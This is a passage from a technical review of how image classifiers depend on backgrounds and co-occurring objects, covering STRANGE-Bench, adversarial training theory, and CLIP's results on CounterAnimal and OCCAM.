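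Gairola and colleagues generated 5,523 scenes for a benchmark called STRANGE-Bench. Each scene contains one main object and up to five others, which are either all typical or all atypical of its usual context. A language model or a simple program plans the layout and writes a caption, and an image generator renders it. SAM 3 then checks that every intended object is present. Other detectors look for unintended objects, since a stray fork could restore the usual context of a knife. The researchers then cut the matching typical and atypical sets to the same size. Together, the checks and this balancing left 44.6% of the rendered scenes. If SAM 3 itself tends to miss objects in atypical contexts, the checks will have removed some of the hardest scenes, and the benchmark will understate the problem.

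The table shows results for Co-DINO, an object detector, and DINOv3, a transformer pretrained without labels and then fine-tuned to list the objects in an image. Co-DINO's score is average precision, which measures how well it finds objects and how accurately it locates them. DINOv3's score is F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Companions | Detector, typical | Detector, atypical | Classifier, typical | Classifier, atypical |
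|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the setting differs) | 90.8 | 87.9 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| 1 | 90.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 | 79.2 |
| 2 | 87.3 | 79.0 | 89.2 | 64.2 |
| 3 | 86.9 | 78.4 | 88.3 | 54.0 |
| 4 | 85.5 | 77.3 | 88.6 | 48.0 |

The classifier's F1 score barely changes when the main object appears with typical objects, but it falls by almost half when the main object appears with four atypical ones. This design changes all the accompanying objects together, so it can reveal a dependence that removing them one by one might miss. The drop does not come from the main object alone, because F1 counts every object in the scene and the accompanying objects are also unusual beside each other. The fixed cut-off of 0.5 may also enlarge the drop, because an object whose probability falls from 0.6 to 0.4 counts as missed even if it still ranks above every absent object.

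Poor rendering is not the main explanation for the classifier's lower accuracy on unusual combinations of objects. In a test on an earlier version of the benchmark, people listed the objects they saw in 100 scenes without companion objects and 100 scenes with objects that never occur together in COCO's training images. They named the main object in 98.3% of the first set and 97.3% of the second, while the classifier identified it in 98.0% and 67.0%. The choice of COCO to define which objects usually appear together matters somewhat more than rendering. When the researchers divided the COCO photographs using statistics from another collection, Objects365, the gaps shrank by 0.5 to 3.9 points but never disappeared.

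### More data, larger models and pasted companions

Training on more images did not reduce the gap. On STRANGE-Bench, it was 10.8 points for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, and 14.7 for OpenCLIP, which was trained on two billion. Across three generations of DINO models of the same size, it rose from 19.3 to 21.5 and then 23.9 points as the training set grew from about a million images to 1.7 billion. The generations also differ in training method, so the additional data may not explain the increase. Larger models had smaller gaps. Between the smallest and largest models tested, the gap fell from 28.1 to 19.8 points for DINOv3 and from 16.5 to 11.0 for OpenCLIP.

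Gairola and colleagues tried to reduce the gap by pasting cut-out objects into training images. Existing methods choose the pasted objects without regard to what is already there. The new method, Anchor-Atypicality Sampling (AAS), takes the largest object $a$ in the image and chooses a class $j$ to paste with probability

$$P(j \mid a) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, A(a,j)\big), \qquad A(a,j) = \frac{1-\mathrm{NPMI}(a,j)}{2}$$

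With their setting of $\beta = 3.5$, a class that never appears with $a$ is about 12 times as likely to be chosen as one with an NPMI of 0.4. The results for the fine-tuned DINOv3 classifier were:

| Training | Gap on COCO photographs | Mean gap on STRANGE-Bench | Score on pairs that never co-occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.5 | 22.2 | 62.6 |
| Pasting real cut-outs | 3.7 | 4.3 | 86.5 |
| Pasting real and generated cut-outs | 4.1 | −0.7 | 95.0 |
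| The same, with AAS | 3.9 | −0.8 | 96.1 |

Ordinary pasting accounts for nearly all of the improvement. AAS adds about a point on the hardest scenes, but that gain may not come entirely from the sampling rule, because the AAS version also trains on 7,805 generated scenes and averages the weights of two networks. Pasting helps much less on real photographs. Training on generated objects may explain part of this difference, since the generated cut-outs come from the same family of image generators as the benchmark. It can't explain the whole difference, because pasting only real cut-outs also reduced the STRANGE-Bench gap from 22.2 to 4.3 points.

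Removing co-occurring objects from the training images worked far less well. In a separate experiment, Gairola and colleagues took COCO images with exactly two kinds of object, erased one kind and filled the hole with plausible scenery. The STRANGE-Bench gap fell only from 20.0 to 18.2 points, and the gap on COCO photographs rose from 4.8 to 5.2. They argue that a network learns to handle the co-occurring objects it has seen with each object. Pasting shows it the same objects alongside many different kinds of object, while erasing just shows it more objects on their own.

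## Adversarial training and background reliance

Gairola and colleagues altered training images to make a network depend less on context. Adversarial training also alters training images, but to protect the network against attacks that change pixels too slightly for a person to notice and can make an ordinary network give the wrong label. It is not meant to change how networks use backgrounds, but it seems to make many of them rely on backgrounds more.

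In the RIVAL10 noise test, Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS of any group, much lower than that of standard ResNets. Background noise was therefore unusually harmful to them relative to noise on the object. Using RCS and the original 1,000-class networks, Singla and colleagues also found that adversarial training made ResNets more sensitive to spurious features.

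These results conflict with a common view that attacks succeed because networks rely on spurious cues. If an attack works by altering a faint pattern that happens to correlate with a label, a network trained to withstand attacks should learn to ignore such patterns. The RIVAL10 paper cites Xiao and colleagues for a link between background reliance and vulnerability to attacks, but the "adversarial" backgrounds in that work were whole scenes chosen to mislead a network, not changes too faint to notice.

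### Why training against attacks can favour spurious features

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi attribute the effect to the attacker's limited budget. If a model uses only core features, the attacker can use the whole budget to perturb them. If the model also uses spurious features, the attacker may have to divide the budget between the two.

They work this out for a linear model that predicts a number $y$ from a list of features $x$. The true relationship is $y = \langle x, \theta^{\mathrm{opt}} \rangle + w$, where the angle brackets mean multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results, and $w$ is random noise. The true weights $\theta^{\mathrm{opt}}$ are zero for every spurious feature. Spurious features are correlated with core ones, but they add no information once the core features are known. Adversarial training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimize

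$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \big(y - \langle x+\delta,\, \theta\rangle\big)^2\Big]$$

This is the same objective as for image classifiers, with squared error as the loss. The norm $p$ determines how the attacker's budget $\varepsilon$ is measured.

In a linear model, the attacker's best move has an exact solution. A change $\delta$ moves the prediction by $\langle \delta, \theta \rangle$, which can't exceed $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $q$ satisfies $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The norm $q$ is called the dual of $p$. The attacker moves the prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong, so $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$ is added to the size of the existing error. Squaring and averaging gives

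$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta) = \sigma_\theta^2 + 2c_1\,\varepsilon\,\sigma_\theta\,\|\theta\|_q + \varepsilon^2\,\|\theta\|_q^2, \qquad c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$$

The term $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the squared error without an attack. The last term is the squared error an attack would cause in a model that otherwise made no errors. The middle term arises because the attack adds to the existing error before the sum is squared, and $c_1\sigma_\theta$ is the average size of that existing error.

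Without an attack, only $\sigma_\theta^2$ remains, and the true weights minimize it. With an attack, training may accept a larger ordinary error in exchange for a smaller $\|\theta\|_q$, even if that means giving weight to spurious features. The norm in the penalty depends on the type of attack:

| Attack | What the budget limits | Norm in the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | Sum of all the changes | Largest weight |
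| $\ell_2$ | Square root of the sum of squared changes | Square root of the sum of squared weights |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Largest change to any one feature | Sum of the weights |

The weights in the last column count by size, ignoring their signs.

### A worked example

Suppose there is one core feature and one spurious feature, which are identical in the training data. The weights $(1, 0)$ use only the core feature, and $(0.5, 0.5)$ use both equally. Both give the same predictions on unaltered training data, so $\sigma_\theta$ is the same and only the penalty can differ.

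Changing the weights from $(1,0)$ to $(0.5,0.5)$ reduces the penalty norm from 1 to $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2} \approx 0.71$ under an $\ell_2$ attack. Under an $\ell_1$ attack, the penalty norm is the largest weight, which falls from 1 to 0.5. Adversarial training therefore favours using the spurious copy. With $\sigma_\theta = 0.1$ and a budget of 0.1, splitting the weight lowers the loss from 0.036 to 0.026 under an $\ell_2$ attack and to 0.020 under an $\ell_1$ attack.

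Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, spreading the weight across both features gives no protection, because the attacker can change both by the full budget at once and the weights sum to 1 either way.

This changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale. Suppose it is always three times the core feature. The weights must now satisfy $\theta_1 + 3\theta_2 = 1$ to give the same predictions as before. Using the spurious feature alone requires a weight of only 0.33, so the $\ell_\infty$ penalty norm falls from 1 to 0.33. The table gives the core and spurious weights with the smallest penalty, and the penalty norm in brackets:

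| Scale of the spurious feature | $\ell_1$ attack | $\ell_2$ attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of the core feature's | 0.75 and 0.75 (0.75) | 0.9 and 0.3 (0.95) | 1 and 0 (1) |
| Equal to the core feature's | 0.5 and 0.5 (0.5) | 0.5 and 0.5 (0.71) | Any split (1) |
| Three times the core feature's | 0.25 and 0.25 (0.25) | 0.1 and 0.3 (0.32) | 0 and 0.33 (0.33) |

Training against $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks gives the spurious feature some weight at every scale, while $\ell_\infty$ training puts all the weight on whichever feature has the larger scale.

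An image feature has a large scale if changing its value requires changing the pixels a lot. Turning a blue sea into a green field takes a large change across much of the picture, while erasing a faint texture takes only a small change.

Relying on the spurious feature causes errors when its correlation with the label breaks. Suppose the core feature is 1, so the right answer is 1, but the spurious feature has the opposite sign from usual. With equal feature scales, the weights $(0.5, 0.5)$ predict 0. When the spurious feature has the larger scale, the $\ell_\infty$ solution $(0, 0.33)$ predicts −1. A model that uses only the core feature still predicts 1.

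Real spurious features are imperfect copies, so using them increases the ordinary error. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi analyzed this case with two core and three spurious features. Under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, the spurious features' share of the squared weights rose with the attack budget and then levelled off. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, it rose only when they increased the scale of the spurious features. When they disturbed the correlations, performance fell more for models that could use all the features than for models restricted to the core ones.

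### What the linear theory leaves out

This theory treats core and spurious features as separate inputs. That roughly fits backgrounds, since a mask can separate their pixels from the object's, but it doesn't fit cues such as an object's colour. The theory also describes the ideal solution with unlimited data, in which a standard model ignores imperfect spurious features, whereas real standard networks do use backgrounds. Because the standard model in the theory has no such reliance to begin with, the theory suggests why adversarial training might increase reliance on backgrounds but can't explain why it would ever reduce it.

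Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, show how a reduction could happen. Their model sorts examples into two classes using one core and one spurious feature. They vary how often the spurious feature agrees with the label and how separable each feature is, meaning how far apart its two values lie relative to the random variation around them. To keep the mathematics manageable, they fit a classifier on clean data, use it to create attacked examples, and fit a second classifier on those.

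With $\ell_2$ attacks, the second classifier did no better than the first on data without the spurious correlation, and often did worse. With $\ell_\infty$ attacks, it could do better when the spurious feature was moderately correlated with the label, or when the correlation was strong but the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one.

A simplified example shows why. An $\ell_\infty$ attack shifts every feature by the same amount towards the wrong class. If the core signal has an average strength of 2 and the spurious signal 1, a shift of 0.5 reduces the core signal by a quarter and the spurious signal by half, so the spurious feature is less useful to a classifier fitted to the attacked data. The effect reverses if the spurious signal is stronger. This agrees with the earlier result that $\ell_\infty$ training favours whichever feature has the larger scale.

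Wang and colleagues confirmed their calculations on artificial data with two features, and some of these tests used ordinary adversarial training, which recomputes the attack at every step. They did not test photographs, because separability is hard to measure in real images. Their result makes exceptions among $\ell_\infty$-trained networks less surprising, but it can't yet be used to predict which networks will be exceptions.

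### Twenty adversarially trained networks

To test their theory on images, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi compared 20 adversarially trained networks with a standard ResNet-18 and a standard ResNet-50. Other researchers had trained the 20 networks on ImageNet, with one ResNet-18 and one ResNet-50 at each of five $\ell_2$ budgets, from 0.25 to 5, and five $\ell_\infty$ budgets, from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

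An $\ell_2$ budget of 3 is small for a 224-pixel image, which has about 150,000 colour values. Spread evenly, it changes each value by about 2/255. But the attacker can concentrate it, for example by changing nine values from 0 to 1. An $\ell_\infty$ budget doesn't allow this because it caps the change to each value.

| Result | $\ell_2$-trained networks | $\ell_\infty$-trained networks |
|---|---|---|
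| Larger background gap on ImageNet-9 than standard networks | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Larger accuracy gap on Waterbirds than standard networks | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| RFS falls as the budget grows | Yes | Yes |
| RCS falls as the budget grows | Yes | No |

The Waterbirds gap is accuracy on birds in their usual scenes minus accuracy on birds in the other kind of scene. To measure it, the researchers fitted a new linear head to each frozen network. On both benchmarks built from pasted images, the gaps generally grew with the attack budget.

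The ResNet-50 trained with the largest $\ell_2$ budget lost 18.9% of its Mixed-Same accuracy when the backgrounds became random, nearly twice the 9.7% lost by the standard ResNet-50. These percentages are relative to each network's own Mixed-Same accuracy, because a less accurate network has less accuracy to lose.

The effect also appeared in five other convolutional architectures trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, including MobileNet and DenseNet. It was less consistent in wider versions of ResNet-50. The wide network trained with the largest $\ell_2$ budget had a background gap 50% larger than that of its standard counterpart, but some of the $\ell_\infty$-trained networks had smaller gaps than the standard network. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain these reductions.

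The RCS exception is harder to interpret. The proposed explanation is that background cues have a smaller scale with 1,000 classes than with ten. RIVAL10's ten classes have very different backgrounds, so turning one class's background into another's takes a large change. With 1,000 classes, a small change may make a background suggest some other class. According to the theory, $\ell_\infty$ training would then stop favouring the background.

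This is plausible, but nobody measured the scale of the features. The two tests also use different heads and masks. A direct test could keep the networks and masks fixed and vary only the number of classes.

### Lower accuracy as an alternative explanation

Adversarial training also makes networks less accurate on ordinary images. The accuracies of the ResNet-50s on ImageNet were:

| $\ell_2$ budget | Accuracy | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Accuracy |
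|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | None | 75.8% |
| 0.25 | 74.1% | 0.5/255 | 73.7% |
| 0.5 | 73.2% | 1/255 | 72.1% |
| 1 | 70.4% | 2/255 | 69.1% |
| 3 | 62.8% | 4/255 | 63.9% |
| 5 | 56.1% | 8/255 | 54.5% |

Lower clean accuracy could explain some of the results. Among the standard networks that Xiao and colleagues tested, less accurate ones tended to have larger background gaps. A network with 56% accuracy might therefore have a large gap because it is a weak classifier, whatever made it weak. Lower clean accuracy can also reduce RFS.

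Lower accuracy probably isn't the whole explanation, because the two kinds of adversarial training had similar accuracies but different effects. In nine of the ten pairs with matching positions on the two budget scales, the $\ell_\infty$-trained network was slightly less accurate. If accuracy alone determined the background gap, the $\ell_\infty$-trained networks should have shown larger gaps at least as often as the $\ell_2$-trained ones. But only five of the ten $\ell_\infty$-trained networks did, compared with nine of the ten $\ell_2$-trained networks. The counts are small and the networks aren't independent, but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts.

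Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi tried to account for each network's ordinary ImageNet accuracy by dividing the network's accuracy on two other test sets by that figure. ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as noise and blur to whole images but leaves objects in their usual surroundings. ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions and places. The ImageNet-C ratio stayed about the same across their networks, but the ObjectNet ratio was lower for adversarially trained networks. They concluded that these networks are less robust specifically when spurious correlations no longer hold.

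The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. ObjectNet also varies object rotation and camera viewpoint, which changes how the object itself looks. Networks that are bad at recognizing objects in unusual poses would have a low ratio even if they ignored backgrounds.

The ratio may also fall simply because a network is weak and the test is hard. Suppose accuracy on ObjectNet fell by one point for every point lost on ImageNet. A network with 76% on ImageNet and 28% on ObjectNet would have a ratio of 0.37. A network that scored 20 points lower on both tests, with 56% and 8%, would have a ratio of 0.14. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) reports that accuracy on both ObjectNet and ImageNet-C closely follows ordinary accuracy, and that ObjectNet is the harder test, with even the best models below 30%.

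The fairest comparison for an adversarially trained network would be a standard network of the same accuracy. In the suite, the standard ResNet-18 has 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet, close to the 70.4% of the ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1. These two networks differ in depth, so a ResNet-50 whose standard training stopped early would be a better control.

### Does the attack budget matter?

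The perturbation budget made little difference to RFS in the RIVAL10 study by Moayeri and colleagues, but in the later study RFS fell as the budget grew.

The RIVAL10 study tested only $\ell_2$ budgets of 1 and 3, while the later study tested budgets from 0.25 to 5. The findings could both be correct if RFS drops steeply at small budgets and changes little between 1 and 3. This is plausible because, in the linear theory, reliance on spurious features levels off as the budget grows.

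Lower accuracy could also explain some of the later decline. In the RIVAL10 study, raising the budget from 1 to 3 lowered the ResNet-50's clean accuracy on the ten classes by about 3.5 points. A budget of 5 would probably lower it further, which could reduce RFS even if the network used backgrounds in the same way.

### Where adversarial weakness comes from

If adversarial training makes networks rely more on backgrounds, spurious cues can't be the only reason networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi therefore tested whether a spurious cue can protect a network against these attacks.

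The researchers trained ResNet-18s in the standard way on CIFAR-10's small photographs, after adding a colour cue. They made most images from five classes redder and most from the other five greener, and gave the remaining images the opposite colour. In the strongest version, 95% of images had their class's usual colour. The attacked test images had the same mix of colours.

Networks trained with a stronger cue were more accurate under attack. Their accuracy advantage over networks trained with an uninformative cue was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images. A brightness cue gave similar results.

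This is unsurprising because the colour change raised one channel by 0.25 (about 64/255), eight times the largest $\ell_\infty$ budget in the twenty-network suite. An attack within that budget can't erase the change, so the network can still use the colour to infer which half of the classes an image probably belongs to.

Backgrounds had a similar effect. The researchers retrained adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-9 pictures with either matching or random backgrounds, then attacked each network on the kind of picture it was retrained on. The networks retrained with matching backgrounds were more accurate, and in nearly all cases their advantage was larger under attack.

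The protection depends on the test images keeping the correlation. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, describe a similar dependence for frequency shortcuts, small sets of fine or coarse patterns that are enough to identify a class. Networks that use these shortcuts can do well on altered test sets that keep most of the original texture, but the shortcuts lower accuracy on sketches and other artistic versions, whose texture differs.

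*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) reports that cutting away the background substantially improved accuracy under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simple attack that changes every pixel value by the same small amount. Networks trained on cut-out objects were also more robust. One reason may be that an attack on a full image can use the background pixels too. In the linear model, every weight on a background feature adds to the $\ell_\infty$ penalty, so removing the feature reduces the penalty.

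*Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) changed how networks were trained instead of changing the test images. In one experiment, when researchers added images with swapped backgrounds to the training of MoCo-v2, a contrastive method, its background gap fell from 11.1 to 3.8 points. Background changes of this kind also improved robustness to adversarial attacks, so in these networks robustness rose as background reliance fell.

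These findings are compatible with the ones on adversarial training, which concern a different question. Removing background cues can make an ordinary network harder to attack, but training a network against attacks can still lead it to keep background cues that are hard to erase. The two sets of findings may also involve different cues. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy summarize a prominent theory that attacks exploit "non-robust" features, which help with classification but change easily. A faint texture could be such a feature, while a wide area of sea would be fairly robust. Adversarial training may make a network rely less on the texture and more on the sea, although both are spurious for the label "ship".

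Çağatan and colleagues also provide evidence that greater background reliance needn't mean greater adversarial weakness. Under attack, SimCLR, which had the second-lowest RFS in the RIVAL10 study, lost 53% of its ImageNet accuracy, while a supervised ResNet-50 lost 55%. If background reliance were the main source of adversarial weakness, SimCLR should have lost clearly more than the supervised network.

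### Edited backgrounds and newer networks

Studies that edit backgrounds directly offer some further evidence that robustness to attacks doesn't carry over to new scenes. *ObjectCompose* (2024) reports that adversarially trained ResNets lost considerable accuracy when the background behind an object changed in ordinary ways. When the researchers instead optimized the new background to cause errors, networks trained with larger perturbation budgets did better. Adversarial training thus helped against deliberate background attacks, but the networks still depended on the background. *ImageNet-E* (2023) reports that on one patterned background, all the robust models tested did worse than a standard ResNet-50.

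Adversarially trained networks have improved greatly since 2022. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four such networks, two convolutional (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). Their accuracies on ordinary ImageNet images ranged from 71.0% to 79.7%.

The researchers used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks disagreed. For example, one network might classify a picture as a lion and the other as a container ship. Then 60 people chose between the two labels. On pictures designed to expose a particular network's errors, its choices matched people's 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about what guessing would give. A person's answer matched the majority choice of other people 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

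These are worst-case pictures, so the near-chance agreement doesn't describe how the networks handle ordinary photographs. But 17 other adversarially trained networks, which played no part in making the pictures, also agreed with individual people less often (67.3%) than people agreed with each other (81.3%). Among these 17, the more robust networks did not agree with people significantly more often. Training against small pixel changes evidently doesn't fully determine which features a network uses for larger changes.

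Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, examined the internals of a transformer after training it further on images with altered fine or coarse detail. The further training changed the model's attention patterns but did not fundamentally change the basic features it had learned. Such training may therefore mostly change how a transformer combines features it already has, including any background features.

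Neither of these 2026 studies measured reliance on backgrounds, so it is uncertain whether the ResNet results apply to adversarially trained transformers. Reznik and colleagues trained all their networks against $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a budget of 4/255. For these attacks, the linear theory predicts more reliance on spurious features only if those features have a large scale. Their Swin-L would be especially useful to test because its ordinary accuracy, 79.7%, is higher than that of the standard ResNet-50 in the 2022 study. If it still had a larger background gap than a standard Swin-L of similar accuracy, low accuracy could not explain the difference.

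## Contrastive pretraining and image-text models

Contrastive pretraining, unlike adversarial training, doesn't use class labels. In the RIVAL10 noise test, networks trained this way had lower relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) than supervised ones. Researchers disagree about how much image-text models such as CLIP rely on backgrounds in ordinary photographs, largely because they decide what caused an error in different ways.

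### Why matched pairs might preserve the background

SimCLR and CLIP minimize losses of roughly the same form. For input $i$ in a batch, the loss is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

Here $s_{ii}$ is the similarity between the outputs for input $i$ and its partner, $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the outputs for input $i$ and the partner of input $j$, and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss falls as $s_{ii}$ rises relative to the other similarities, so any feature that identifies the partner helps reduce it, whether or not that feature belongs to the object.

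SimCLR makes a pair by randomly cropping and altering one photograph twice. If one crop of a ship photograph shows the hull and some sea, and the other shows only sea, the network has to represent the sea to match them, because they share nothing else. One hypothesis is that random cropping therefore encourages networks to rely on backgrounds. This isn't specific to contrastive training, since supervised networks usually train on random crops too, and a crop that shows only sea still has the label "ship". MoCo-v2 had a smaller background gap when trained with swapped backgrounds, which fits the hypothesis, but the swaps also made the training images more varied.

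CLIP trains one encoder for images and another for text. If a caption reads "a polar bear on the snow", representing the snow helps match the image to the caption. Even if captions mention only the bear, CLIP can learn to associate the words "polar bear" with snow when most of the photographs contain it.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, analysed this association in a linear model with one core and one background feature. In a simplified version, the core feature is about 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The background feature is about 2 or −2, and its sign matches the class in 95% of training pairs. Training weights each image feature by its covariance with the core feature in the captions, which gives weights of about 1.5 for the core feature (with some random variation in it) and 1.8 for the background. On a picture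 with a core value of 1 and the wrong background, the score is $1.5 \times 1 - 1.8 \times 2 = -2.1$, so the model picks the wrong class. If the background feature were only as strong as the core one, the model would classify this picture correctly.

The theorem shows that CLIP's training can fail in this way, but it doesn't show that CLIP does worse than supervised training. To compare them, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two of OpenAI's CLIP models on nine classes of object against coloured backgrounds. In training, 80% of each class's pictures shared a background colour. In the test with changed colours, the backgrounds had colours associated with the other classes.

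| Fine-tuning | ResNet-50, usual colours | ResNet-50, changed colours | ViT-B/16, usual colours | ViT-B/16, changed colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 68.3% | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| Captions naming the object | 95.7% | 0.8% | 97.9% | 21.0% |
| Captions naming object and colour | 94.1% | 0.2% | 97.1% | 1.7% |
| Class labels | 94.4% | 5.3% | 94.8% | 1.3% |

Guessing would give 11%, so most of the fine-tuned models were following the colour. Training on captions instead of class labels did not reliably reduce this. Naming the colour in the caption made the transformer much worse on changed colours, as the caption hypothesis predicts, but the ResNet was already close to zero without this. The colours barely affected the models before fine-tuning, so the experiment shows how easily CLIP can learn a background cue but doesn't measure how many it learned in pretraining.

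### SimCLR and CLIP on RIVAL10

Moayeri and colleagues found that CLIP models had lower relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) than supervised models, for both ResNets and transformers. SimCLR, which they tested only with a ResNet-50, had lower RFS than every other group except the adversarially trained ResNets.

The SimCLR comparison is better controlled than the other in one respect, because SimCLR and the supervised ResNet-50 have the same architecture and were trained on the same ImageNet photographs. But SimCLR was less accurate on clean RIVAL10 images (93.9%, compared with 99.1% for the supervised network), and its lower accuracy could itself reduce its RFS.

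Clean accuracy is less of a problem for the CLIP transformers, since CLIP ViT-B/16 reached 99.2% and the supervised ViT-B/16 reached 99.6%. However, their pretraining data differ greatly. The study lists CLIP's data as YFCC100M, which has about 100 million images, whereas *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives 400 million image-text pairs for OpenAI's model. With either dataset, the lower RFS could come from the images and captions rather than from contrastive training.

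The linear head is another confound. People often use CLIP without one, matching images to phrases, and Moayeri and colleagues left this zero-shot use to future work. A head trained on RIVAL10 can learn from about 2,000 ship photographs that water predicts "ship". The text encoder was not trained on those photographs, but it may have learned the same association from captions. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, so the RIVAL10 result may not hold for zero-shot use.

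### CounterAnimal: the same species in different places

CLIP's zero-shot accuracy depends on the background in images made by pasting animals onto new scenes. On Waterbirds, it recognized 88.3% of waterbirds over water and 70.1% over land, according to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*. To test for this dependence in unedited photographs, Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings.

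The project *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?* collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs for each of a number of ImageNet animal classes. It discarded photographs that were mislabelled or damaged, showed several classes, or had a badly obscured or small animal. Each remaining photograph's background was labelled by hand as one of 14 types, such as snow, grass, sky or tree. The project then ran a CLIP model on the photographs and kept the classes whose accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each class, the background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group. The resulting dataset has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The project's web page calls the groups "common" and "counter".

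The model used for this selection was a small ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, a web collection. It recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. Across all classes, its accuracy was 67.1% on the easy photographs and 37.0% on the hard ones.

The groups reflect which backgrounds were difficult for this model, and those are not always the rare ones. Wang and colleagues counted backgrounds among the top 100 search results for each animal in LAION-5B, a larger web collection, and found that easy backgrounds were usually more common. For polar bears, they counted 17 pictures with snow and one with grass. Exceptions included the arctic fox, with 23 pictures on snow (easy) and 26 on grass (hard).

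Every other CLIP model they tested also did worse on the hard photographs, usually by less. ImageNet-trained networks tended to have smaller gaps than CLIP models of the same architecture, and the paper describes them as more robust to these spurious features. But when Wang and colleagues repeated the selection with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in place of CLIP, the ImageNet networks lost this advantage:

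| Network | Training data | Gap when CLIP selected the groups | Gap when ResNet-50 selected them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (selected the first set) | LAION-400M | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp (filtered) | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| ResNet-50 (selected the second set) | ImageNet | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |
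| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 7.7 | 12.7 |

Each selecting network's gap is more than 10 points smaller on the set the other selected. Some of that difference is probably specific to the selecting network, but it can't all be, since the ImageNet-trained ViT and ConvNeXt also had much larger gaps on the photographs that ResNet-50 selected. This supports the view of Wang and colleagues that different training collections teach different spurious features, but it doesn't show that either kind of training is more robust in general.

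Prompt wording also affects the gap. Averaging over 80 phrases, instead of using only "a photo of" plus the animal's name, reduced it from 30.2 to 23.5 points for the CLIP model used for selection.

Larger CLIP models had smaller gaps. Among models trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion image-text pairs, the gap fell from 24.2 points for the smallest to 10.6 for the largest. Adding data helped less. For ViT-L/14, moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B reduced the gap only from 17.6 to 16.0 points, while training on the filtered DataComp collection reduced it to 9.4.

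### Removing the background with OCCAM

Photographs of animals in different places differ in more than the background. CounterAnimal's easy flamingo photos show the birds in water and its hard ones show them against the sky, so many of the birds in the hard photos are probably flying. Flying changes a flamingo's outline, which might make it harder for CLIP to recognize against any background.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether backgrounds caused the accuracy gap between the two groups by removing them. If backgrounds caused the whole gap, accuracy on the two groups should become about equal. The paper's method, OCCAM, uses a segmentation model to outline every object in a photograph. For each outline, it paints everything else grey, crops the picture to a square around the object and enlarges it. CLIP classifies each picture,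 and OCCAM keeps the one for which CLIP gives the correct label the highest probability.

For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the gap fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. It stayed at about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and about 6 points for a ViT-H/14 trained on another filtered collection. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that factors other than background make the hard photographs harder, though backgrounds also contribute.

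Using the correct label to choose the outline doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. Choosing the outline on which an ensemble of five CLIP models was most certain, without using the label, gave a gap of 8.8 points for OpenAI's model. On Waterbirds, which has exact masks, the label-based method chose something other than the bird in only 5 of 100 sampled pictures.

OCCAM enlarges the animal as well as removing its surroundings, so some of the 6.5-point reduction in the gap may come from the larger size. Outline errors could instead have made the reduction too small, because a vulture in a tree is probably harder to outline than one in the sky, and a poor outline would preserve the gap even if the background had caused it. The grey surroundings are also unlike most of CLIP's training images. The remaining 8.5 points are therefore only a rough estimate of how much harder the animals themselves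 are to classify.

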